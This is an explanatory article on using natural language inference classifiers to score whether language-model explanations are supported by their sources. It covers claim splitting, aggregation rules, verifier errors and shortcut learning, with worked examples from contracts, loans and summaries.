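# Natural language inference as a measure of whether model explanations are faithful, and its reliability on legal and financial text

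## Entailment, explanations and the two meanings of faithfulness

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The text taken as given is the premise, and the text tested against it is the hypothesis. A reader or a program gives the pair one of three labels: entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if it conflicts with it, and neutral if it does neither.

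Since about 2019, researchers have used programs trained for this task to grade text written by language models. Suppose a model answers a question about a contract and explains its answer. The evaluator treats the contract clause as the premise and each checkable statement in the explanation as a hypothesis, then reports the share of statements that follow from the clause as "faithfulness". That word has a second meaning in research on explanations, and a good score in one sense is not evidence of a good score in the other.

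### The three labels and where they came from

The best-known examples of the labels come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to paid workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from the original. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the original doesn't give the dogs' age or their reason for running. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

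Even here, the label assumes that both sentences are about the same dogs. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there were two. Bowman and colleagues mostly removed the problem by tying every pair to a single photo. It returns when a contract has two termination fees and an explanation mentions "the termination fee", because there is no photo to settle which fee is meant.

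The task is ten years older than the captions. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it up as a competition called "recognising textual entailment" and described it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, a European research network. Search, question answering and summarisation all depend on recognising that one wording implies another, and the organisers wanted a common test of that ability. They counted a statement as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text, given ordinary background knowledge. One pair combines a text about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal with the statement that the cardinal died in 1993. The statement does not strictly follow, since he could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the organisers marked the pair as true because the inference was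 very probable.

Later work kept that standard. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, asked whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", and allowed everyday knowledge, such as that a prime minister is a citizen of the country in question. The same round tried a three-way answer (yes, no, unknown) in place of the original two. The organisers also discarded 19.2% of the test pairs because the annotators disagreed about them. In these pairs, the hypothesis was typically more specific than the text, or stated as fact what the text gave only as someone's opinion. Both faults are common in machine-written explanations, so it is a little unfortunate that the benchmark excluded so many of the doubtful cases.

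Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic, where the conclusion must be true whenever the premise is. This looseness does little harm with news stories, but it matters more with contracts, because parties litigate over the difference between what a clause probably means and what it commits them to.

Larger datasets turned the competition into a source of usable tools. The early datasets held about a thousand pairs, while the caption corpus, SNLI, holds 570,152, enough to train a neural network. Annotators agreed well on SNLI overall, but less well on neutral pairs (0.60) than on entailment (0.72) or contradiction (0.77), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The lower agreement on neutral pairs matters for grading explanations, because an invented detail is usually neutral towards its source. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding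 through Inference*, then added MNLI, 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. They avoided material too difficult for untrained annotators.

### Why evaluators took it up

Before 2019, researchers usually graded a machine-written summary by comparing its words with those of a summary written by a person. ROUGE, the standard measure, counts shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context, so synonyms can count as matches too. Both measure resemblance, so a false sentence can score well if it closely resembles a true one. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and the same sentence with "not" added, where nearly every word matches but the meaning is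 the opposite. An explanation can likewise reuse all the right keywords and still negate the point or swap cause and effect, which is why *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) uses entailment probabilities instead.

Language models readily make this kind of error because they build new sentences from the source's own words. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a news article which said that Prince George was about to become an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth. A system's summary of it said that the prince was due to give birth. For the same study, crowdworkers checked 100 summaries from each of three systems against the news articles and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. The system with the fewest errors had the lowest ROUGE scores.

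They then tested whether NLI programs could pick a correct summary from several that a summariser had produced for the same article. Each program chose the candidate whose sentences followed best from the article. On a sample where a correct candidate was always available, the summariser's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. The best program, a version of Google's BERT model trained on MNLI, cut this to 28.0%, but two of the other four did worse than the summariser. On a fresh set of articles, a program that had helped slightly in the first test raised the error rate from 26% to 29%.

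*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave the strongest early support for using entailment to measure faithfulness. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such span. The researchers then measured how well automatic scores matched these judgments, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. ROUGE reached 0.197 at best and BERTScore 0.190. The entailment probability reached 0.431, even though the entailment model had been trained on pairs of single sentences and was applied here to whole articles.

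That was more than double the figure for the other measures, but it still indicated only moderate agreement. Maynez and colleagues also pointed out that a system can cheat by copying the first sentence of an article, which always follows from the article and so scores perfectly. A model that explained its reading of a clause by repeating the clause would score equally well.

Larger comparisons have supported the ranking of the methods. *TRUE*, a 2022 survey of consistency metrics, gave each metric a score that can be read as the percentage chance that it ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. Averaged over nine datasets, a large NLI model scored 81.5, BERTScore 71.4 and plain word overlap 63.8. However, NLI scores do not agree closely with human judgments on every kind of text. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of summaries of clinical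 trials, the average entailment score had a correlation of only 0.304 with human faithfulness ratings.

### Support, reasoning and truth

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The applicant's file records two late card payments and eleven months in the current job. A language model, asked to explain the refusal, writes that the applicant paid late twice and has been in the job for less than a year. Both statements follow from the file, so the explanation would get a perfect entailment-based score. But it is worthless as an account of the decision, because the software would still have refused the loan if the applicant had paid on time for a decade.

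The explanation has **source support**, meaning that what it says follows from its source passage. It lacks **reasoning faithfulness** because it does not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The entailment metric tests source support. Although the file can establish that the payments were late, it contains nothing about whether they caused the refusal, so a careful reader would label the causal statement neutral. But if an evaluator splits the explanation into plain statements of fact, the word "because" can drop out, and the remaining statements easily pass the entailment test.

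Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, focus on reasoning faithfulness, which they contrast with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will trust it without good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to an NLI program, which reads the source and the explanation but has no access to the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that there is still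 no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, so researchers have to rely on indirect experiments.

Both properties differ from **truth in the world**. One summary that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly placed the London mayoral election in 2016, though the article did not mention the year. Of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support, presumably because the journalists knew more than the article said. A summary can also be supported but false, as when it repeats a revenue figure that a company misstated in its filing. In the BBC study, the entailment score correlated less with truth (0.264) than with support from the article (0.431).

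A faithful explanation can also describe bad reasoning. *ICE* (2026), which proposes a test of reasoning faithfulness, warns that a model may rely on a spurious correlation and that an explanation can accurately report this reliance. In the loan case, a faithful explanation would have named the postcode, but the bank still should not have made the decision.

The published terminology does little to distinguish these meanings. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, but makes clear that it means supported by the given text, regardless of outside facts. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) defines a "faithfulness score" as the percentage of sentences that follow from a set of documents. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses the word differently. It calls a machine-written refusal letter "fully faithful" because the reason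 given, the length of the requested loan, agrees with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Readers who see "faithful" without a definition in a product description or results table should find out which two things the evaluator compared.

### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier is any model that judges support, whether a small NLI classifier, a model trained for fact-checking, or a general language model with suitable instructions. Its entailment score is the probability it assigns that a given premise entails a given hypothesis. To get a verdict, the evaluator picks a cut-off, often 0.5, and treats claims that score above it as supported.

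The choice of verifier can change the result. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) graded the explanations that recommender systems attach to their suggestions, once with an NLI model and once with a large language model. The explanations scored poorly with both methods, but the ranking of the systems differed.

Of the two errors a verifier can make, the more dangerous is to pass a claim that the source does not support. The false entailment rate is the share of unsupported claims that get through in this way:

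false entailment rate = unsupported claims marked as supported ÷ all unsupported claims

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, 100 of which are unsupported. It correctly passes all 900 supported claims but also passes 30 of the unsupported ones. Its accuracy is 97%, but its false entailment rate is 30%. The evaluator reports that 93% of the claims have support when the true figure is 90%, and nobody will recheck the 30 unsupported claims that passed.

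NLI programs can give high scores to false sentences. One article in the study by Falke and colleagues reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summary said instead that the house was "built for inspection" a day after his death. All five NLI programs gave the false sentence an entailment probability between 96% and 99%.

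Falke and colleagues suspected domain shift, a difference between the text a verifier was trained on and the text it is used on. Williams and colleagues had already measured how large the effect can be. A model trained on photo captions labelled 86.7% of new caption pairs correctly, while the same design trained on MNLI, which covers ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, labelled 60.7% correctly. Contracts and company filings differ from photo captions much more than telephone calls do.

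### Who relies on the scores

In law, the immediate users are people who build and compare research tools. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) evaluated eight systems that search a body of law and then write an answer, using questions on the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. They split each answer into claims and gave each claim an entailment label. Between 8% and 48% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law, contained at least one claim labelled neutral or contradicted.

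One system, built on GPT-5, failed on 36.2% of the data protection answers when both unsupported additions and contradictions counted as failures, but on only 5.3% when contradictions alone counted. Most of its failures were therefore unsupported additions, which a lawyer may find harder to spot than a plain contradiction.

A lawyer who picks a tool because of such figures bears the risk of any errors the verifier missed. Das and colleagues point to a case where a court imposed sanctions after a filing cited decisions that an AI system had invented. Subtler errors, such as leaving out one condition of a real provision, may surface only after a client has acted on the advice.

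In finance, the same kind of score can help an analyst check generated summaries of company filings, or help a lender check customer letters drafted with a language model. If a wrong debt figure passes the analyst's check, it goes into a valuation or a credit decision. For the lender, US law also requires a creditor that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on credit scoring systems, under which those reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". The rule exists partly to expose discrimination, since a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Checking the letter against the applicant's file would not catch this. Checking it against a record of the factors the software scored,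 and how much each one counted, would come closer to what the law requires, provided the record is accurate.

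## How an explanation is turned into an entailment score

Evaluators usually compute a faithfulness figure in six steps: they choose the source passage, split the explanation into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, run the verifier, turn its scores into labels, and combine the results into one number. Some choices in these steps can change that number by tens of percentage points even if the explanations stay the same.

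In an invented example, a confidentiality agreement contains the clause "The recipient must return all copies within 30 days of termination, except copies the law requires it to keep." A language model explains the clause: "When the agreement ends, the recipient has to return its copies. It has 30 days to do so and may not keep anything. This clause is standard in the industry."

### Choosing the source passage

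The evaluator chooses the premise from all the text the model could have drawn on. Here the premise is the clause. If the premise is too narrow, it won't support some correct statements. For example, if a definitions section elsewhere in the agreement counts emails as copies, a statement that the recipient must return emails would be correct but neutral towards the clause alone. If the premise is too wide, it may include a similar clause from another agreement that supports a statement that is wrong about this one.

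The evidence available to the verifier can change the score substantially. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* set a baseline for its faithfulness score by applying it to existing passages that people had judged relevant to a set of search queries. These passages scored 54.6% when a single other relevant passage had to support each sentence, and 84.3% when up to five passages from a larger pool could support it together. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the verifier had. Long sources add the problem of finding the right passage.

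### Splitting the explanation into claims

This step turns an explanation into a list of claims. The evaluator can leave the explanation whole, split it into sentences, or split it further into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. The example gets one score for a mixture of right and wrong statements if it is left whole. Splitting it into sentences still leaves one that joins the correct time limit to the false statement that the recipient may not keep anything, so the evaluator needs atomic claims to separate the two.

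A verifier may accept a partly unsupported claim because one part of it is supported. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this repeatedly in multi-part claims that the system had not split. Splitting can also make real support easier to detect. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) give the example of a summary sentence saying that Lufthansa had launched a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supported only the first part. Against the article's sentence about the court case, the full summary sentence got an entailment score of 0.37 on the study's scale, while the first part alone got 7.81. The unsupported part got at most 1.74 against any sentence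 in the article.

Splitting text into finer units does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared several levels of splitting on six sets of news summaries. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, for which guessing gives 50%. With the full article as the premise, scoring the summary as a whole gave 72.3%, and scoring it sentence by sentence gave 76.4%. With single article sentences as premises, splitting the summary's sentences into short units that each describe one fact lowered balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4%. In a separate test against graded human scores, sentences and smaller units did almost equally well. Glover and colleagues concluded that no single level is best for every dataset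 and measure.

The kind of text probably explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a faithful summary would score higher than an unfaithful one. Splitting sentences raised it from 71.4% to 73.9% for summaries of scientific papers, whose sentences combine many facts, but lowered it from 76.2% to 73.3% for CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which have short sentences close to the article's wording. An explanation of a contract clause, with its conditions and exceptions, is probably closer to the scientific summaries.

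The best size for a claim also depends on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, built claims containing one to sixteen facts and found that different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. One small Llama model did best with two facts per claim. Splitting single facts further produced nearly empty claims, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*. Such claims almost always pass, so they raise the score without testing the explanation.

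Each small claim also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by about five points on one dataset when every part had matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every part brought almost no gain, and on another dataset, parts without matched evidence lowered balanced accuracy by about five points. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent benefit from atomic claims, at two to four times the cost. For claims about numbers, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and led the language model's reasoning off track. Splitting explanations of financial figures may cause the same problem.

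Splitting a sentence can also change its meaning. A careless split of "If the buyer cancels, the seller must refund the deposit" produces "The buyer cancels" and "The seller must refund the deposit", neither of which follows from the contract. Splitting can drop attributions too. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a language model that turned a phrase about Einstein's recognition of the constant speed of light into a claim about light alone. In a court opinion, the same error would present a party's allegation as the court's finding.

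Finally, the splitter determines the number of claims, which is the score's denominator. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on the same 396 chatbot answers, using the same language model, and got between 7,475 and 29,036 claims. An explanation with one error scores 75% if the method extracts four claims and 90% if it extracts ten.

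### Making each claim readable alone

The second sentence of the example begins "It has 30 days to do so". A verifier given only this claim cannot determine who "it" is or what has to happen, so the evaluator, usually using a language model, rewrites the claim as "The recipient must return its copies within 30 days of termination."

Rewriting a sentence as a standalone claim can add too little context or too much. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. It looks complete, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of another industry and mark the claim false. In another example, the text mentioned the Curiosity rover and the extracted claim called it NASA's. That is true, but the text did not mention NASA, so an evaluator would count the rewriter's addition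 against the explanation. Across the four methods, between 0.8% and 10.9% of extracted claims did not follow from their source answers. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, puts added context in square brackets so that a reviewer can see it. It also skips a sentence if the surrounding text does not make its meaning clear.

An NLI model can mislabel even a well-rewritten claim if the premise contains unresolved pronouns. An appendix to the Claimify paper gives an example. To check that claims followed from the answers, the researchers first gave an NLI model the original sentence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. One premise was "However, it was not implemented until 1998," and its hypothesis was "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998." The model labelled the pair neutral because the premise doesn't establish that "it" is Plankalkül or that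 Plankalkül is a programming language, although the preceding sentence in the answer established both.

On a sample of 80 claims, this set-up disagreed with the researchers' labels 32 times. Adding the question and the surrounding sentences to the premise cut the disagreements to 12. But the longer premise often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model still had trouble with claims that combined details from several places. A general language model with suitable instructions disagreed with the labels 5 times. The sample is small, but the gap between 32 and 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Contracts often refer back to earlier text with phrases such as "such party" and "the foregoing", so an evaluator who names the subject in the claim should also name it in the premise.

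### Running the verifier and labelling the claims

An NLI classifier takes the premise and one claim and returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction that add up to one. The results for the invented example are as follows.

| Claim | Entailment score | Verdict at a cut-off of 0.5 | Careful reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient must return its copies on termination | 0.97 | Supported | Entailment |
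| The recipient must do so within 30 days | 0.94 | Supported | Entailment |
| The recipient may keep nothing | 0.81 | Supported | Contradiction |
| The clause is standard in the industry | 0.10 | Not supported | Neutral |

The third claim leaves out the exception for copies that the law requires the recipient to keep, but the verifier marked it as entailed. The verifier accepted one of the two unsupported claims, so the false entailment rate is 50%.

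To get labels from the probabilities, the evaluator can apply a cut-off, chosen through calibration, to the entailment score or take the label with the highest probability. The two rules can disagree. For example, a claim with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction counts as entailed under the second rule but fails a cut-off of 0.5.

A low entailment score can mean either that the source doesn't address a claim or that it contradicts it. The remark about the industry might score 0.10 for entailment, 0.87 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. The false claim "The recipient has 90 days" might also score 0.10 for entailment, but 0.05 for neutral and 0.85 for contradiction. A lawyer could ignore the first claim or look it up elsewhere, but would have to correct the second. If an evaluator reports both as "unsupported", the lawyer can't tell which kind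 of problem a tool has.

Some scorers subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability. This separates the two claims, which score 0.07 and −0.75, but makes a score near zero ambiguous, because the claim may be neutral or the verifier may have assigned equal probability to entailment and contradiction. Subtraction also performed worse in the comparison by Glover and colleagues. When both article and summary were split into sentences, its balanced accuracy was 69.0%, against 75.1% for the entailment score alone. They also noticed that the public code for SummaC, a scorer for summaries, subtracts by default, although the SummaC paper describes the entailment score alone, so two teams that report a SummaC score may have calculated different things.

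It is safer to report the three counts separately, as two claims entailed, one neutral and one contradicted. The neutral count needs particular care. In *Faithful by Design*, people rated 51 clinical trial summaries on six dimensions, and the NLI measures correlated most weakly with the ratings for unsupported claims.

### Combining the claims into one figure

The last step combines the four claims' scores into a single figure. The usual rules give very different results for the example: the mean entailment score is 0.705, the share of claims scoring above 0.5 is 75% (three out of four), and the minimum score is 0.10. A careful reader would judge two of the four claims to be supported.

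The mean hides the error about keeping copies because a false claim with a score of 0.81 adds almost as much as a true one. The share above 0.5 hides it completely, and also counts a claim at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. The minimum marks the explanation as doubtful, but only because of the fairly harmless remark about the industry. If the model left that remark out, the mean would rise to 0.907, the share to 100% and the minimum to 0.81. The explanation would look nearly perfect, and a client who relied on it might hand over records that the law requires the client to keep.

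Padding has a similar effect on the averages. If the model restated the return duty four more times, scoring 0.97 each time, the mean would rise to 0.84 and the share to 88%, but the minimum would stay at 0.10.

Under the strict rule for labelling a whole explanation, one contradicted claim makes it a contradiction. If no claim is contradicted, one neutral claim makes it neutral, and it counts as entailed only if every claim is entailed. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, tested this rule on the photo-caption data and found that it missed many entailed hypotheses. Small verifier errors accumulate across claims. If a verifier correctly passes 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, an explanation with ten supported claims passes only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Huang preferred to add up each label's probabilities across the claims and choose the label with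 the largest total. A single verifier error is then less likely to change the result, but so is a single error in the explanation. In the clause example, the entailment probabilities add up to 2.82 out of a possible 4, so the whole explanation would count as entailed.

Human annotators also seem to average across sentences. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. One unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful by the usual definition. The researchers had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the mean and the minimum of those judgments with the human labels. The mean matched the labels better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries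 labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. A developer who picks the aggregation rule that best matches such labels may therefore choose one that overlooks isolated errors.

A system's overall score depends on whether we pool the claims from all its explanations or score each explanation separately and average the scores. Suppose one explanation has two claims, both supported, and another has eight, of which four are supported. Pooling the claims gives six out of ten, or 60%. Averaging the two explanations' scores, 100% and 50%, gives 75%. Averaging produces a higher score than pooling when a system's short explanations are more accurate than its long ones.

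### When two measures reverse a ranking

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* shows how these choices can affect a comparison of real systems. The study covered six systems that explain recommendations for products in five Amazon categories. A language model extracted short statements from customers' reviews, such as "the material feels cheap", and a program assembled them into a reference paragraph for each review. The researchers measured precision, the extent to which the reference supported the statements in a system's explanation.

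Two methods scored the generated statements against the reference text. In the first, a language model compared each statement with the full reference paragraph. In the second, an NLI classifier compared each statement with every reference statement separately and kept the highest entailment score. Both methods averaged the results. For mobile phones and accessories, the language model ranked a system called XRec first, with a precision of 32.3%, and an older system called NRT last, with 11.1%. The NLI measure ranked NRT first, with 24.8%, and XRec last, with 10.4%. XRec also came first on one measure and last on the other for clothes, beauty products and sports goods.

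The researchers attribute the disagreement to the size of the premise. If a generated statement combines two points from a review, the full paragraph can support it even when neither point does alone. This is plausible, but the two measures also used different verifiers, so the study cannot separate the effect of premise size from that of the verifier. It also has no human ratings of the explanations that could show which ranking was right.

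NRT's high NLI precision may also reflect repetition of common statements. The researchers point out that a system can raise its precision by producing a few statements that are common in the data. To check for this, they measured recall by reversing the comparison and testing how much of the reference the explanation covered. NRT's recall on phones was 3.7%. Measuring recall would also be useful for contracts because precision alone does not detect omissions. An explanation of the clause that mentioned only the duty to return copies and the time limit could get a high score on every claim, but testing whether it covered the exception would reveal the omission.

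### Why explanations are harder to score than summaries

A useful explanation goes beyond its source, whereas a summary is supposed to restate it. Suppose the model had written: "The agreement ended on 1 March, so the recipient has until 31 March. It should ask a lawyer before destroying any records. Clauses like this protect trade secrets." The first sentence is inferred from the clause and a date found elsewhere. The second is advice, which is neither true nor false. The third is background knowledge that is probably correct but absent from the clause. Each of these sentences could lower the entailment score, even though a client might value it.

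Evaluators can filter out such material. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that advice, opinion, speculation and interpretation are not checkable facts, and Claimify removes them before it extracts claims. This makes sense for answers to general questions, but in law the client is often paying for the interpretation. If an explanation includes the conclusion that the exception covers tax records, a filter may discard the one statement the client will act on. Evaluators would do better to test inferences against a premise that includes the missing facts, check background knowledge against a separate source, and report how many statements they set aside.

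Existing metrics detect these additions poorly. In a Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) had a language model explain its verdicts on 350 political claims and scored the explanations with four automatic metrics. One of them, FactCC, is a classifier that predicts whether a source supports a sentence, much like an NLI verifier. The others used a prompted language model, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and a method that generates questions from the explanation and looks for the answers in the evidence. The four metrics' scores were almost uncorrelated, with pairwise correlations between −0.12 and 0.09.

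When Marinov then added three sentences on unrelated subjects to the explanations, FactCC's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.70. The score was 0.94 when the three added sentences were on the right subject but unsupported by the evidence. The metrics in the thesis relied on small or older models, and a current verifier might do better. Anyone who plans to rely on one can test it by adding a plausible but unsupported sentence to some explanations and checking whether the score falls.

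## The classifiers and what they learn from their training data

A verifier's ability to detect a plausible but unsupported sentence depends on how it scores a pair of texts and on its training examples. Most NLI classifiers are cross-encoders, and their best-known weaknesses come from the sentences that paid workers wrote as training data.

### From two texts to three probabilities

A cross-encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis together, as one sequence of tokens with a marker between the two texts. In each layer of the network, the numbers that represent a token take in information from the tokens of both texts, so the network can compare "90 days" in a claim directly with "30 days" in a clause. The network has to process the clause again for every claim. Encoding each text separately would take less computation, since a long contract would need encoding only once, but a single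 "not" is easily lost when a whole text is reduced to one list of numbers.

The network's output is three numbers called logits, one per label, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If z stands for a logit and e is the constant 2.718, the entailment score is:

p(entailment) = e^z(entailment) ÷ [e^z(entailment) + e^z(neutral) + e^z(contradiction)]

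Suppose the logits are 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. Raising e to these powers gives 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Only the differences between the logits matter, so 13, 11 and 9 would give the same result. The three probabilities also add up to one for any input, even one with a blank premise. A probability of 0.867 therefore means that entailment scored much higher than the other two labels, not that the classifier found a lot of evidence.

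The entailment score also depends on which labels go into the formula. Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common source of ready-made NLI tools, has a function that uses an NLI model to sort texts into topics. When it scores each topic independently, it drops the neutral logit and applies softmax to the other two. Suppose an evaluator uses this method to check the remark that a confidentiality clause is standard in the industry, and the logits are 0 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. With all three labels, the entailment score is 0.02. Without neutral, it is 0.88, so the unsupported remark passes.

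During training, a program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In the first example, the loss is 0.14 if the correct label is entailment and 2.14 if it is neutral. The program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pairs. Using any pattern that predicts the labels will reduce the loss, even if the pattern is unrelated to whether one text follows from another.

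### Two shortcuts

Two groups tested how well a classifier could do without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI correctly, while guessing would get about a third right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, and their model did better on six of them than always choosing the most common label.

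The clues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to write a false caption is to include a word like "nobody" or "not". To write a true one, a worker could make the original vaguer. To write a neutral one, which might be true, a worker could add a detail or a purpose. Even the sample captions in the SNLI instructions fit this pattern. "There are animals outdoors" is vague, and the neutral caption adds that the puppies are running "to catch a stick".

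The other shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the hypothesis often doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. When the hypothesis did not follow, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. The models could learn this shortcut from MNLI, which contained 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap where the label was entailment and only 261 where it was not. A model that always answered "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time.

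Both shortcuts favour an explanation that copies its source. Suppose a language model explains the confidentiality clause by repeating word for word the duty to return all copies within 30 days, but leaves out the exception for copies the recipient must keep by law. The explanation is wrong, but all its words appear in the clause in the same order. It also has no negation or added detail, so its wording resembles the entailed hypotheses in the training data.

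Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier would give logits of 0, 0 and 2 for entailment, neutral and contradiction if it used only the meaning of the two texts. The entailment score would be 0.11, and the statement would fail. If the word overlap adds 3 to the entailment logit, the score rises to 0.71. If the affirmative wording adds another 1, it reaches 0.87. An explanation in the model's own words that made the same mistake would gain less from overlap, so a comparison of two systems could favour the one that copies more.

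The wording shortcut can also lower a score. A correct explanation of a clause that forbids disclosure will probably contain "not", which in the training captions was a sign of contradiction. An evaluator can test for this shortcut by scoring the claims against unrelated clauses. If the scores stay high, they depend on the wording of the claims and depend little on the source.

Later datasets made the shortcuts less useful. For VitaminC, annotators took a Wikipedia sentence from before and after a factual edit and wrote statements that one version supported and the other refuted. The same statement then appears with both labels, so a classifier can't get the label from the statement alone. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people tried to write hypotheses that would fool a trained model, so existing shortcuts solve fewer of the pairs.

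### The large NLI models of 2022

By 2022, the strongest NLI verifiers were much larger than BERT. *TRUE* compared twelve metrics on eleven existing datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. It converted every dataset's labels to either consistent or inconsistent, and measured how well each metric ranked individual texts. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured how well metrics ranked whole systems, which is less useful for deciding whether to accept or reject one explanation.

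The NLI model was T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, trained further on ANLI. The score was its entailment probability with the whole source as the premise. It averaged 81.5, where guessing gives 50, slightly higher than any other single metric. SummaC, which compares one pair of sentences at a time, reached 81.4, and Q², which generates questions from the text and checks the answers against the source, reached 80.7. A smaller version of T5 trained on ANLI scored 76.8. Averaging the scores of the three leading metrics gave 86.0, so their errors differed considerably.

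Two of the datasets show how much the apparent value of word overlap depends on a benchmark's composition. PAWS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words. In one pair, the first sentence says that Tommy Lee produces the tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums, and the second swaps their names. A count of shared words scored 51.1 on PAWS, about the same as guessing, while the T5-11B model scored 86.4, which is good evidence that the large model had learned more than overlap. In BEGIN, a set of dialogue replies, the supported replies shared many more words with their sources than the unsupported ones did. The count of shared words scored 86.4 there and the NLI model only 82.6, so a verifier that relied on word overlap would have looked excellent.

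All three leading metrics still missed some small errors, such as a generated text that called "philately" "actually a french word" when its source described it as the English version of a French word. Some also rejected harmless personal remarks. For example, two of them marked a reply as inconsistent when it accurately reported the evidence for a therapy and then added "so I'm going to try that for now".

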